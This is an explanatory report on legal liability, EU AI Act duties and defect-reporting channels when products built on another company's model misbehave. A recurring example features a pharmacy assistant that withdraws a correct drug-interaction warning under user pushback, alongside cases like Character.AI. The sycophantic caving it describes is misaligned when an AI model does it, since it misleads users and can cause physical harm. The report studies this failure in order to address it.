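| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The firm's fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion × 15 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The firm would need about 333,000 times as much computing to reach the threshold. One example in the guidelines uses an assumed speed of 150 trillion useful operations per second for an A100, a common AI processor. At that speed, one A100 would complete the firm's fine-tuning in 80 minutes and would take about 51 years to reach the threshold.

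The firm may not know how much computing the original training took, especially for a hosted model. If it can't estimate the figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. If the firm uses a provider's fine-tuning service, it might not count as the company that modified the model, because the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor and the firm never receives them.

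The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test. A company whose modification did meet it would normally have to document only its own changes and the data it used, and apply a copyright policy to that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the company would also have to notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55.

A threshold based on computing power spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer and less accurate by fine-tuning them on only a few thousand rewritten replies. A product maker that did the same would almost certainly stay far below the threshold, so Article 53 wouldn't require it to document the loss of accuracy. The original provider's documents would still describe the model as it was before fine-tuning. For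 a high-risk product, the maker's separate duties on risk and accuracy would partly fill this gap.

The one-third test appears to be unchanged. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page still presented the July 2025 text, with no notice of a revision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in April and July 2026 for guidelines on these models, but the thresholds and deadlines it describes match the 2025 text, so the dates are probably mistakes. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission has said it may change its approach as companies use more computing power to modify models.

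### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require measures to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving inaccurate information or refusing access to a model, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication.

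The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers when the discussions aren't enough. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, Mätzler writes. The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for product makers.

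The requests went to more than 30 providers. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, though the Commission published no full list. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two sets of requests. One concerned the safety of the most advanced models, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents gained access to other organisations' systems that summer. The other concerned copyright and transparency and focused on providers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or hadn't published summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety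 incidents.

No enforcement action reported by early December 2026 concerned a behavioral defect in a product built on another company's model. The AI Office may have asked about such defects in its questions on Article 55, but no published account mentions this.

If the pharmacy firm persuaded the AI Office that its model provider had hidden a serious tendency to give in under pressure, the most likely result would be better documentation. The AI Office would probably have to show that the tendency created a systemic risk before it could require changes to the model itself.

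## Liability after harm: the Character.AI lawsuit and the EU product liability directive

Unlike a duty to repair, a duty to compensate the people a product has hurt doesn't require a company to change the product. Having to pay can still lead to repairs, because a company may find it cheaper to prevent injuries than to compensate people for them.

Suppose the pharmacy assistant sometimes omits warnings, and this injures two customers a year at an average cost of €150,000 each. An output check costing €60,000 a year would prevent 80% of that harm, or €240,000. If every injured customer recovers the full loss, the firm saves money by adding the check. If only one in ten recovers the full loss and the rest recover nothing, the check saves the firm only €24,000 a year in claims, so paying the claims is cheaper. The rules on evidence and proof therefore affect whether anyone fixes the product.

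Which company pays for the harm also affects whether a defect gets fixed. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) points out that a systematic flaw in a model reaches every product built on it unless something downstream catches it. Suppose retraining the model would cost €2 million and spare each of 100 product makers €30,000 a year in injury claims. No product maker would pay for the retraining alone, but the model provider would if it had to bear the full €3 million a year itself.

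### The claim against Character.AI and Google

Character.AI is an app in which people chat with invented characters. Character Technologies developed both the app and the language model behind it. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, died by suicide.

Garcia blamed the app's design in her complaint. She alleged that it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and used characters that imitated human mannerisms and often insisted they were real people. She claimed negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company was careful.

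Garcia also sued Google because of its history with Character Technologies. The company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed the language model LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it in 2021 on safety and fairness grounds. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google. Google later supplied the startup with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it licensed the startup's model and rehired both founders in a $2.7 billion deal. Google's spokesperson replied that the companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not made the app "or any component part of it", according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025).

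### What the May 2025 ruling decided

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed.

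Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Conway wrote that Google would not count as a supplier merely because the startup had used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. Conway found these allegations enough for a claim that Google had substantially participated.

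The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped the startup cause harm. Ordinary business services don't count as such help, but Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its services to the startup. Garcia also alleged that Google had warned of LaMDA's dangers in its own research.

The pharmacy firm's model provider, by contrast, sells much the same service to thousands of customers and usually has no part in designing their products. Conway cited an earlier case in which even a company that designed car seats with the carmaker had not substantially participated in building them into the car. An injured pharmacy customer would probably have to show that the model itself was defective, and the ruling gives little guidance on when a general-purpose model is defective. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, describes the "complex history" between Google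 and Character.AI. That history is another reason not to read the ruling as covering every model provider.

The defendants also argued that the app was a service, so product liability did not apply. Conway treated it as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas or expressions in it. This distinction is hard to apply to sycophancy. The pharmacy customer could blame his injury on a design that gives in under pressure, and the company could answer that he is really complaining about one false sentence.

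The defendants' broadest argument was that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred the whole case. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech.

### How the case ended

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, before any court had decided whether Garcia's allegations were true, whether Google had supplied a component or whether the app had caused the death. The agreement also covered lawsuits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen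 the case. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability.

The lawsuits may still have changed the product. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats and introduce age checks. By then, the company faced a growing number of lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*), so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed.

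### The EU's new rules on defective products

EU legislation has settled some of the questions that the Florida case left open. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products remain under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, can bring them under the new rules.

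The new directive counts software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. Its introduction names AI systems and treats their providers as manufacturers, but excludes "information", such as the content of an e-book. A company might therefore argue that a wrong answer about ibuprofen is only information. It could cite a 2021 ruling under the old directive, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an inaccurate health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The customer has the better argument, because the assistant generates its answer by running software, and the new directive covers damage that software causes when it runs. No court has yet ruled on this.

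A component can be intangible, such as a model or an online service that the product needs to work. If a defective component makes the product defective, the injured person can claim from the component's maker, the product's maker or both, and each can owe the full amount. The component's maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or the product maker's instructions.

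Free and open-source software is exempt from the directive if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A firm that builds an exempt model into a paid product is still liable for the model's defects. It's less clear whether the exemption protects a commercial AI company that gives a model away. In *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Januschewsky, an Austrian businessman writing for other small software makers, suspects that a business connection matters more than whether the model is free.

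### Updates and missing updates

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates that another company supplies with the manufacturer's consent.

If the pharmacy firm uses an alias instead of a dated version of the model, it has arguably consented to the provider's updates. An update like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025 could then make the firm liable for injuries even if the firm itself had changed nothing. The provider could also be liable as the maker of the component.

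The manufacturer also loses this defence if the defect comes from a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". The directive's introduction discusses this mainly in connection with cybersecurity, but the article is not limited to security holes. A pharmacy firm that stays on an old version of a model after learning that a newer one keeps its warnings could therefore be in a weak position. But the existence of a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

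The EU product liability directive states that it imposes no obligation to provide updates. A court can use it to make a model provider pay for harm, but not to order the provider to retrain the model.

### Evidence and proof

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This would be very difficult for someone whose only evidence is a chat on their phone, so the directive makes it easier in two ways.

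If the pharmacy customer presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court must order the company he is suing to disclose relevant evidence. He could ask for the assistant's instructions, the log of his conversation and any tests of how often the assistant drops correct warnings. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile existing data into a new document. The customer would have more power to obtain the provider's test results than the pharmacy firm has under its contract.

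But the directive does not regulate disclosure by companies outside the case. If the customer sued only the pharmacy firm, he would depend on national law to get the model provider's tests, which gives him a reason to sue both companies.

Courts must also presume some facts unless the company disproves them. They presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it must disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Once the customer has established a defect, courts presume it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

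Another presumption applies in technically complex cases. If a defect or a causal link would be excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the customer only has to show that it is likely. The directive's introduction gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the customer does not have to explain how the AI works.

### Which losses count

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. National law determines whether the injured person can recover money for pain and suffering.

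Discrimination and purely financial losses do not by themselves qualify for compensation under the directive. The applicant whose score the hiring assistant lowered would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination at work.

### The pharmacy customer's claim

Suppose the man on warfarin takes ibuprofen after the assistant withdraws its warning, and the bleeding puts him in hospital. If the new rules cover the assistant, he could claim against up to three companies.

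| Company | What he must show | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy firm | The assistant was unsafe and its answer led to his injury | He was partly at fault for rejecting the first warning |
| Model provider | The model was itself defective and made the assistant defective | The firm's prompt, fine-tuning or design caused the problem |
| Pharmacy chain | It sold the assistant under its own name, or failed to identify the maker or its own supplier within a month of his request | It named the firm in time |

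His claim against the pharmacy firm is the strongest. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and for a product meant to prevent harm, courts must consider whether it failed to do so. He doesn't have to find out whether training, fine-tuning or the prompt caused the failure, because the firm is also liable for defects in the components it chose. He would still have to persuade the court that he took the ibuprofen because of the assistant's second answer. A court could reduce his compensation if he was careless, but a customer who questions a warning is using the assistant in a foreseeable way.

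The model provider could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a general-purpose model to be a safe medication adviser, and that every model sometimes gives in. The firm's comparison tests would then be important evidence. The provider could plausibly blame the firm's additions if the tests showed that the finished assistant gave in far more often than the bare model, but this defence would be much weaker if the bare model gave in nearly as often. The provider also could not easily claim that the defect was impossible to discover, since researchers have measured sycophancy for years.

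Disclaimers don't protect either company from liability to an injured person. The directive forbids contract terms that limit or exclude that liability, and a notice that AI can make mistakes does not make an unsafe product safe.

Contracts can still affect which company ultimately pays. A company that has compensated the customer may claim a share from the others under national law, and the caps and indemnities in the providers' standard terms could shift much of the cost back to the pharmacy firm. That would weaken the provider's reason to retrain its model. If the pharmacy firm went bankrupt, however, the indemnity would be worth little and the provider could have to bear the whole cost.

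The directive also lets small software suppliers agree with the product maker that the maker will not pass such claims on to them. This could help a small business that supplies the assistant's drug database software, but not a company the size of OpenAI. The German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), which the law firm Covington updated in August 2026. Germany's government considered the rule unnecessary because contract law already allows such agreements.

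### Which countries are ready

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Twelve other countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress.

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had only a ministry draft, and its parliament's website still showed no government bill on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured customer may have to rely on the old national law for the time being.

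National laws will also differ on some points. Finland, for example, plans to keep holding manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

### American proposals to divide liability

In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would divide liability between the companies that develop AI systems and those that deploy them. The bill would let people sue developers over defective systems. Companies that deploy a system would be liable as developers mainly if they substantially modified or deliberately misused it. The pharmacy firm might count as a developer because it builds its own system around the model.

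Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI to serve clients, provided the developers publish certain information about the system's design and limits. A pharmacist who relied on the assistant could bear more of the risk, but the protection would probably not apply when a customer used the assistant directly. Congress had passed neither bill by the end of 2025.

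California's AB 316, a narrower rule, took effect on 1 January 2026. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not set each company's share of the liability, so the pharmacy firm and its model provider could still blame each other.

### Whether liability would drive providers away

Critics fear that if model providers have to pay for injuries, they will stop serving health care and other sensitive fields. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, argues that strict liability could leave society worse off by discouraging AI systems whose benefits are large but hard for a court to see. For example, a medication assistant might prevent many dangerous drug combinations without anyone noticing, while the one injury it causes leads to a lawsuit.

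Providers have an incentive to withdraw, because a single injury claim could cost them far more than the pharmacy firm pays. Banning medication products may be simpler than improving the model. The pharmacy firm might then switch to a weaker model whose developer is harder to sue. Character.AI also responded to its legal troubles partly by removing a group of users, and the families' lawyers worried about the effect on teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots.

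European legislators are having a similar argument. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member of the European Parliament responding to the worry about innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison is only partly fair, because a general-purpose model has many more uses than a charger.

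Under the EU directive, a model provider is liable only if the model itself is defective, and it can escape liability by proving that the product maker's design was the cause. A provider can also require customers with sensitive uses to test their products and carry insurance, and can charge them more for the added risk. Some providers may still refuse to supply these customers. That would be a loss where the customer's assistant prevents more harm than it causes, but reasonable where the provider knows that its model drops warnings and will not fix it.

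## How reports of defects reach the model provider

When the pharmacy assistant drops a correct warning, the customer's complaint has to pass through the pharmacy chain and the small firm to reach the model provider, and either may leave out something the provider needs to repair the defect. Many of the provider's reporting channels accept only reports of security holes, so the complaint may fit few of them.

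### One complaint on its way to the provider

Users rarely complain about sycophancy when it happens. If a man on warfarin wants to take ibuprofen and the assistant tells him he can, he has nothing to complain about unless he bleeds. Even then, he may not connect the bleeding with a chat he had two weeks earlier.

Suppose he does, and tells the pharmacist. His complaint might travel like this:

| Who passes it on | What arrives | What may go missing |
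|---|---|---|
| Customer, to the pharmacy chain | "The app said it was safe" | The correct first answer, and his objection to it |
| Pharmacy chain, to the small firm | A support ticket with a date and a summary | His name and medicines, which staff remove for privacy |
| Small firm, to the model provider | A message that the model gives dangerous advice about drugs | The system prompt, the database entry and any fine-tuning |
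| Provider's support staff, to its researchers | One more complaint about a wrong answer | The model version, and any sign that the user's objection caused the error |

The first loss of detail may be the worst, because the summary "The app said it was safe" leaves out that the model first answered correctly and then changed its answer under pressure. The summary suggests instead that the model lacks information about the two drugs. An engineer who reads only that might add a better drug database, which would do little to fix this defect. The small firm can recover the whole conversation if it stores its chats and the ticket gives the time and the customer's account.

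Defect reports often omit the model version because reporting systems don't ask for it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and drew on consultations with 49 experts. Model developers told the researchers that a useful report gives the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, such as through a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the 12 systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. If the pharmacy firm uses an alias, the name alone won't show which version dropped the warning. The firm's software should therefore record the exact version with every reply where the provider supplies it.

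The provider will also want to see the fault for itself. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same conversation can end differently each time. If the assistant drops this warning in 12% of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is

0.88ⁿ

If a defect appears in 12% of independent runs, the chance of missing it is 88% with one run, 28% with ten and 4% with 25. An engineer who tries the conversation once or twice and closes the ticket will usually miss the defect.

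### What privacy and deleted records hide

A provider that runs a model on its own computers processes every conversation, but it may not be able to look one up later. Providers commonly delete business customers' conversations after a set period, and some let certain customers opt out of storage. Suppose the provider deletes them after 30 days. If the man bleeds two weeks after his conversation and his complaint takes another three weeks to reach the firm's engineers, the provider will have deleted its copy. If the firm buys the model through a cloud company, the provider may never have had a copy.

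Schnurr points out that a firm using a model through an API typically has no access to the provider's system logs. The firm can see what it sent and what came back, but may not be able to tell whether one of the provider's filters intervened. He suggests that providers share relevant logs when the maker of a high-risk product suspects a risk, with safeguards for trade secrets.

Some of this secrecy has good reasons. A conversation about warfarin reveals details about a person's health, and a provider that kept every such conversation for years would create a new risk. The firm also has a commercial reason to withhold its system prompt, which may account for much of the difference between its product and a competitor's.

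The firm can avoid both problems by sending a test instead of the original conversation. It could invent a customer with the same medicines, run the exchange 100 times on the provider's bare model and count how often the warning is missing. If the warning is missing about as often as in the finished product, the provider needs neither the man's chat nor the firm's prompt. If it is missing only when the prompt is used, the firm can shorten the prompt line by line until it finds the part that causes the problem.

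### Which reports the providers accept

A firm can report almost anything through a support ticket or feedback email, but the providers don't promise an answer in their standard terms. OpenAI also has a form for reporting content, which Longpre and colleagues describe as open to general users and developers. Of OpenAI's forms, it is probably the best fit for the pharmacy firm. In Longpre and colleagues' comparison, it was the only one of the four model providers' forms with neither a process for sharing reports with other affected organisations nor a way to make them public.

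Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find faults, mostly exclude ordinary behavioral defects. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks and ways around its content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI may still consider a flaw that leads directly to user harm if it has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A dropped warning about bleeding could meet the harm condition. The remediation condition is harder to meet, because reducing sycophancy usually means retraining the model rather than changing a specific line of code.

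Google pays up to $20,000 for a flaw in its AI products, but not for jailbreaks or alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Hallucinations don't qualify either, and Google wants people to report faults in content through the feedback tools inside its products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Someone using Google's own app can do that, but a manager using a hiring assistant built on Gemini would see the assistant maker's feedback button, if there was one, not Google's.

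Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the bounty and disclosure policies of many AI companies and found that they treated harmful output and hallucination inconsistently. Seven companies excluded some AI faults as expected model behavior, and eight excluded some because the reporter couldn't show enough impact. Either reason could exclude sycophancy, because providers already know that their models sometimes give in, and a dropped drug warning doesn't affect computer security.

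Refusing to pay for reports of behavioral defects is reasonable. Anyone can get a wrong answer out of a chatbot in a few minutes, and a reward for each one would attract so many reports that the useful ones would be hard to find. But OpenAI can also assign a security hole a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue, so that everyone affected can refer to the same fault. Its policy for assigning these numbers excludes model behavior, including hallucinations, so two pharmacy firms that report the same behavioral defect have no shared number to identify it.

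### Outside researchers and incident databases

Outside researchers can test a model more thoroughly than a customer can, but they have trouble getting results to the provider. *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, says that researchers commonly either email the developer privately and hear nothing more, or post the flaw on social media. MIT researcher Shayne Longpre says in the article that neither approach ensures a repair. Publicity sometimes works, as PIRG's report on the Kumma bear showed, but a dropped warning in a small firm's product is unlikely to make the news.

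Public databases collect cases of AI failure from many companies. The AI Incident Database draws on news reports, while the AI Vulnerability Database takes submissions from users. These databases can show that a kind of failure keeps happening, but their entries may lack the detail needed to fix it.

*AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children*, the OECD incident monitor's entry on the AI toy Kumma, consists mainly of a short AI-generated summary, with no transcript or system prompt. According to the summary, the toy was using GPT-4o when it explained how to light matches, but in PIRG's tests the step-by-step instructions for matches came from Mistral Large. An OpenAI engineer who relied on this entry would be investigating behavior that came from another company's model.

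The same entry classifies the case as realised harm to children, although adult researchers had obtained the answers in tests. Anyone counting injuries from such a database should check the original reports first.

### One report for every company with the same flaw

In 2025, Longpre and colleagues at Stanford, MIT and other institutions proposed a system modelled on the way software companies handle security holes. According to Stanford HAI, it had three parts:

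- a standard report, with rules for good-faith testing, such as protecting privacy and doing no harm to users
- protection from lawsuits and account bans for researchers who follow those rules
- a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would pass reports between companies and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them

The third part addresses shared flaws, which are common among models, especially if their developers used similar training data or designs. At present, whoever finds a shared flaw has to report it to each company separately. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to reach a dozen organisations.

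The standard report is now available through FLARE-AI, a free online tool that Zhu and colleagues released on 1 July 2026. Users first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool does not accept such material and refers it to the authorities. If the pharmacy firm had found its defect in testing, it would answer no to all three questions and file a hazard report. After the man bled, it would file an incident report.

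FLARE-AI's form has only six compulsory fields but can expand to 30. FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable version of the report and suggests which developers, security agencies and databases should receive it, but the reporter decides where to send it.

Adoption has been slow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the tool, but at its release it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. It keeps no central copy of reports, so it doesn't provide the public record of flaws and repairs that the 2025 proposal included. Legal protection for researchers is still incomplete. OpenAI, for example, bans "unsolicited safety testing". Standards bodies are working on a common format for reporting AI incidents.

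The tool also does not yet address the flaws the pharmacy firm most needs to report, which pass down a supply chain through fine-tuning or a connection to another company's model. Longpre and colleagues leave these for future work. A report about the pharmacy assistant would have to explain which layers the firm had added and what happened without them.

Forwarding reports may help less with sycophancy than with a new jailbreak, because every large provider already knows that models can give in to users. A set of 200 scripted conversations in which a model drops warnings about blood thinners would be more useful than a general report, since each provider could run it on its own models the same day.

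### Reporting an incident under Article 73

Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties begin, Article 73 will require the maker of a high-risk product to report a serious incident to the authorities in the country where it happened. The maker will also have to investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action.

Suppose the hiring company discovers that its assistant has unfairly lowered the scores of older applicants since the spring. It needs to know whether the model changed then and whether other customers have seen the same thing. The provider may be the only one with the answers. Schnurr finds that Article 73 requires the product maker to cooperate with the authorities but does not similarly require its suppliers to help with the investigation. Suppliers have to help only as far as Article 25(4) covers it.

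The hiring company should therefore settle the details in advance in its written agreement with the provider. It could set a deadline for replies and require the provider to preserve relevant logs once it receives an incident report. Schnurr also wants suppliers to share information about incidents in other products that use the same component. This could warn the hiring company about a defect before it harms the company's own applicants.

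If the provider has signed the Code of Practice and its model has systemic risk, a report may also start the 15-day deadline for telling the AI Office about serious harm to someone's health. A clear message from the pharmacy firm about the man's bleeding would make it hard for the provider to claim later that it hadn't known.

### Complaining to the Commission under Article 89(2)

Product makers can also complain about a model provider to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, gives the procedure. The product maker fills in a form in any official EU language, signs it and emails it. The product maker must explain why it counts as a downstream provider, give reasons for the complaint and include enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The Commission encourages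 supporting documents and doesn't accept anonymous complaints.

The complaint must concern a breach of Articles 53 to 55, and none of these articles prohibits a model from giving in to users. If the pharmacy firm reported only the defect, that the model abandons 12% of its correct answers, it would not be alleging a breach.

The firm would have a better case arguing that the provider knew of a serious limitation and left it out of the documentation. It usually can't prove what the provider knew, but an earlier defect report could help. If the firm sent its test results in March and the documentation still didn't mention the problem in September, the firm could show that the provider had six months to investigate and add a warning.

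The channel doesn't cover Article 25, so the hiring company can't use it against a provider that refuses to sign the required agreement. The European Commission describes a separate tool that lets anyone complain about AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, these are mainly systems whose maker also developed the model and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A complaint about ChatGPT could qualify. A national authority would normally supervise the pharmacy assistant, under the division of work in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

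No complaint under Article 89(2) appears to have become public, though some may exist, since the Commission treats complaints confidentially. But PPC Land notes that the Commission keeps the complainant's personal data for ten years after closing a file, and that the accused provider can see the file to defend itself. A small firm that complained would be formally accusing, under its own name, the company its product depends on. The Commission's anonymous reporting tool is for individuals with a professional connection to the companies it covers, such as an employee of the model provider who has seen its test results.

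### The list of known faults in medical device software

Medical device makers have long relied on software from other companies. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls much of it SOUP, or software of unknown provenance. The device maker must specify what it needs the software to do and record the exact version. If a failure of the software could contribute to a dangerous situation, the maker must also check any list of known faults the supplier has published for that version.

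The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says in its guidance on off-the-shelf software that a device maker using such software gives up control of the software's development but stays responsible for the device's safety. The FDA also asks whether the maker has a current list of the software's known bugs.

For example, the maker of a pump that delivers drugs into a vein might read that the clock in the pump's operating system jumps back an hour when summer time ends. The maker would have to check whether this could make the pump repeat a dose. If so, it could add its own safeguard or wait for a corrected version of the operating system.

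Neither the standard nor the guidance requires the supplier to publish a list of known faults or fix them, so the device maker has much the same responsibility as the pharmacy firm. But the device maker often has better information, because many software suppliers publish their known faults and the version that fixed each one.

A list for a model would need more detail, since its faults appear only some of the time. An entry might look like this, with invented figures:

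| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | The dated name of one model version |
| Fault | Abandons correct answers when the user objects without evidence |
| Test | 1,000 drug questions answered correctly at first, one objection to each |
| Caving rate | 12% (margin of error: 2 points either way) |
| Correction rate | 45% of 200 wrong answers, after a valid objection |
| Worse when | The user claims to be a doctor |
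| Partial remedy | A tested instruction for the system prompt, which cuts caving to 5% but correction to 30% |
| Status | Present in the next version, at 9% |

The pharmacy firm would use this the way the pump maker uses its list of bugs. The fault could remove a warning about bleeding, so the firm would need an output check or a fixed answer. It would also see that the suggested instruction eliminates a third of the valid corrections. The firm's own assistant has a different prompt and different customers, so the figures wouldn't apply to it exactly, but the firm could use them to decide what to test.

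Even if a model's behaviors can't all be listed, providers could start by publishing the faults that product makers have reported along with a repeatable test. Product makers would then also have somewhere to send such reports. A published entry might be used as evidence against the provider in court. That risk is real, but product makers could guard against a fault they knew about, and researchers already publish how often many models cave when users push back. Some of the reports that providers release with new models include similar results, but not in a list that providers update when customers find new faults.

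### The attorneys general's letter

In the United States, pressure for better reporting has come from state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers. On 9 December 2025, a group of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Attorneys General, 2025). By "delusional" they meant output that is false or likely to mislead, including output that makes a chatbot seem human. The group had 42 members, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). They cited several deaths, including that of Megan Garcia's son, and warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking state law.

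They asked the companies to commit to 16 measures by 16 January 2026. Several would change what happens to a defect report:

- a public log of incidents and corrective measures
- a published response time, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs
- details of any resulting changes to training data, fine-tuning and evaluations
- statistics on complaints about sycophancy
- direct notice to users whom harmful outputs may have affected
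- complaint channels, with anonymous options, that the company has tested
- recall of a product if the company can't stop its dangerous outputs

The attorneys general were writing mainly about consumer chatbots, and some of these measures would be hard to apply to products built on a model. The provider doesn't know who the pharmacy's customers are, so the firm or the chain would have to notify them. A provider can withdraw a version of a hosted model but can't recall copies that product makers have downloaded. The public log would probably help the pharmacy firm most, because the firm could check whether others had already found the same defect and whether the provider was working on it.

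The letter was a request, and no company appears to have published a reply to it.

Ten months later, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Five of them, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia, had signed the letter. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) reports that Iowa alleged ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia while pretending to be agreeable and compassionate. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and would keep improving them. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

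The letter may have led to the lawsuits, but Levy's report doesn't connect them. States sometimes win changes by suing. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The new lawsuits concern ChatGPT, which OpenAI both trains and sells, so even a similar settlement might not give the pharmacy firm a better way to report a defect in its own product.
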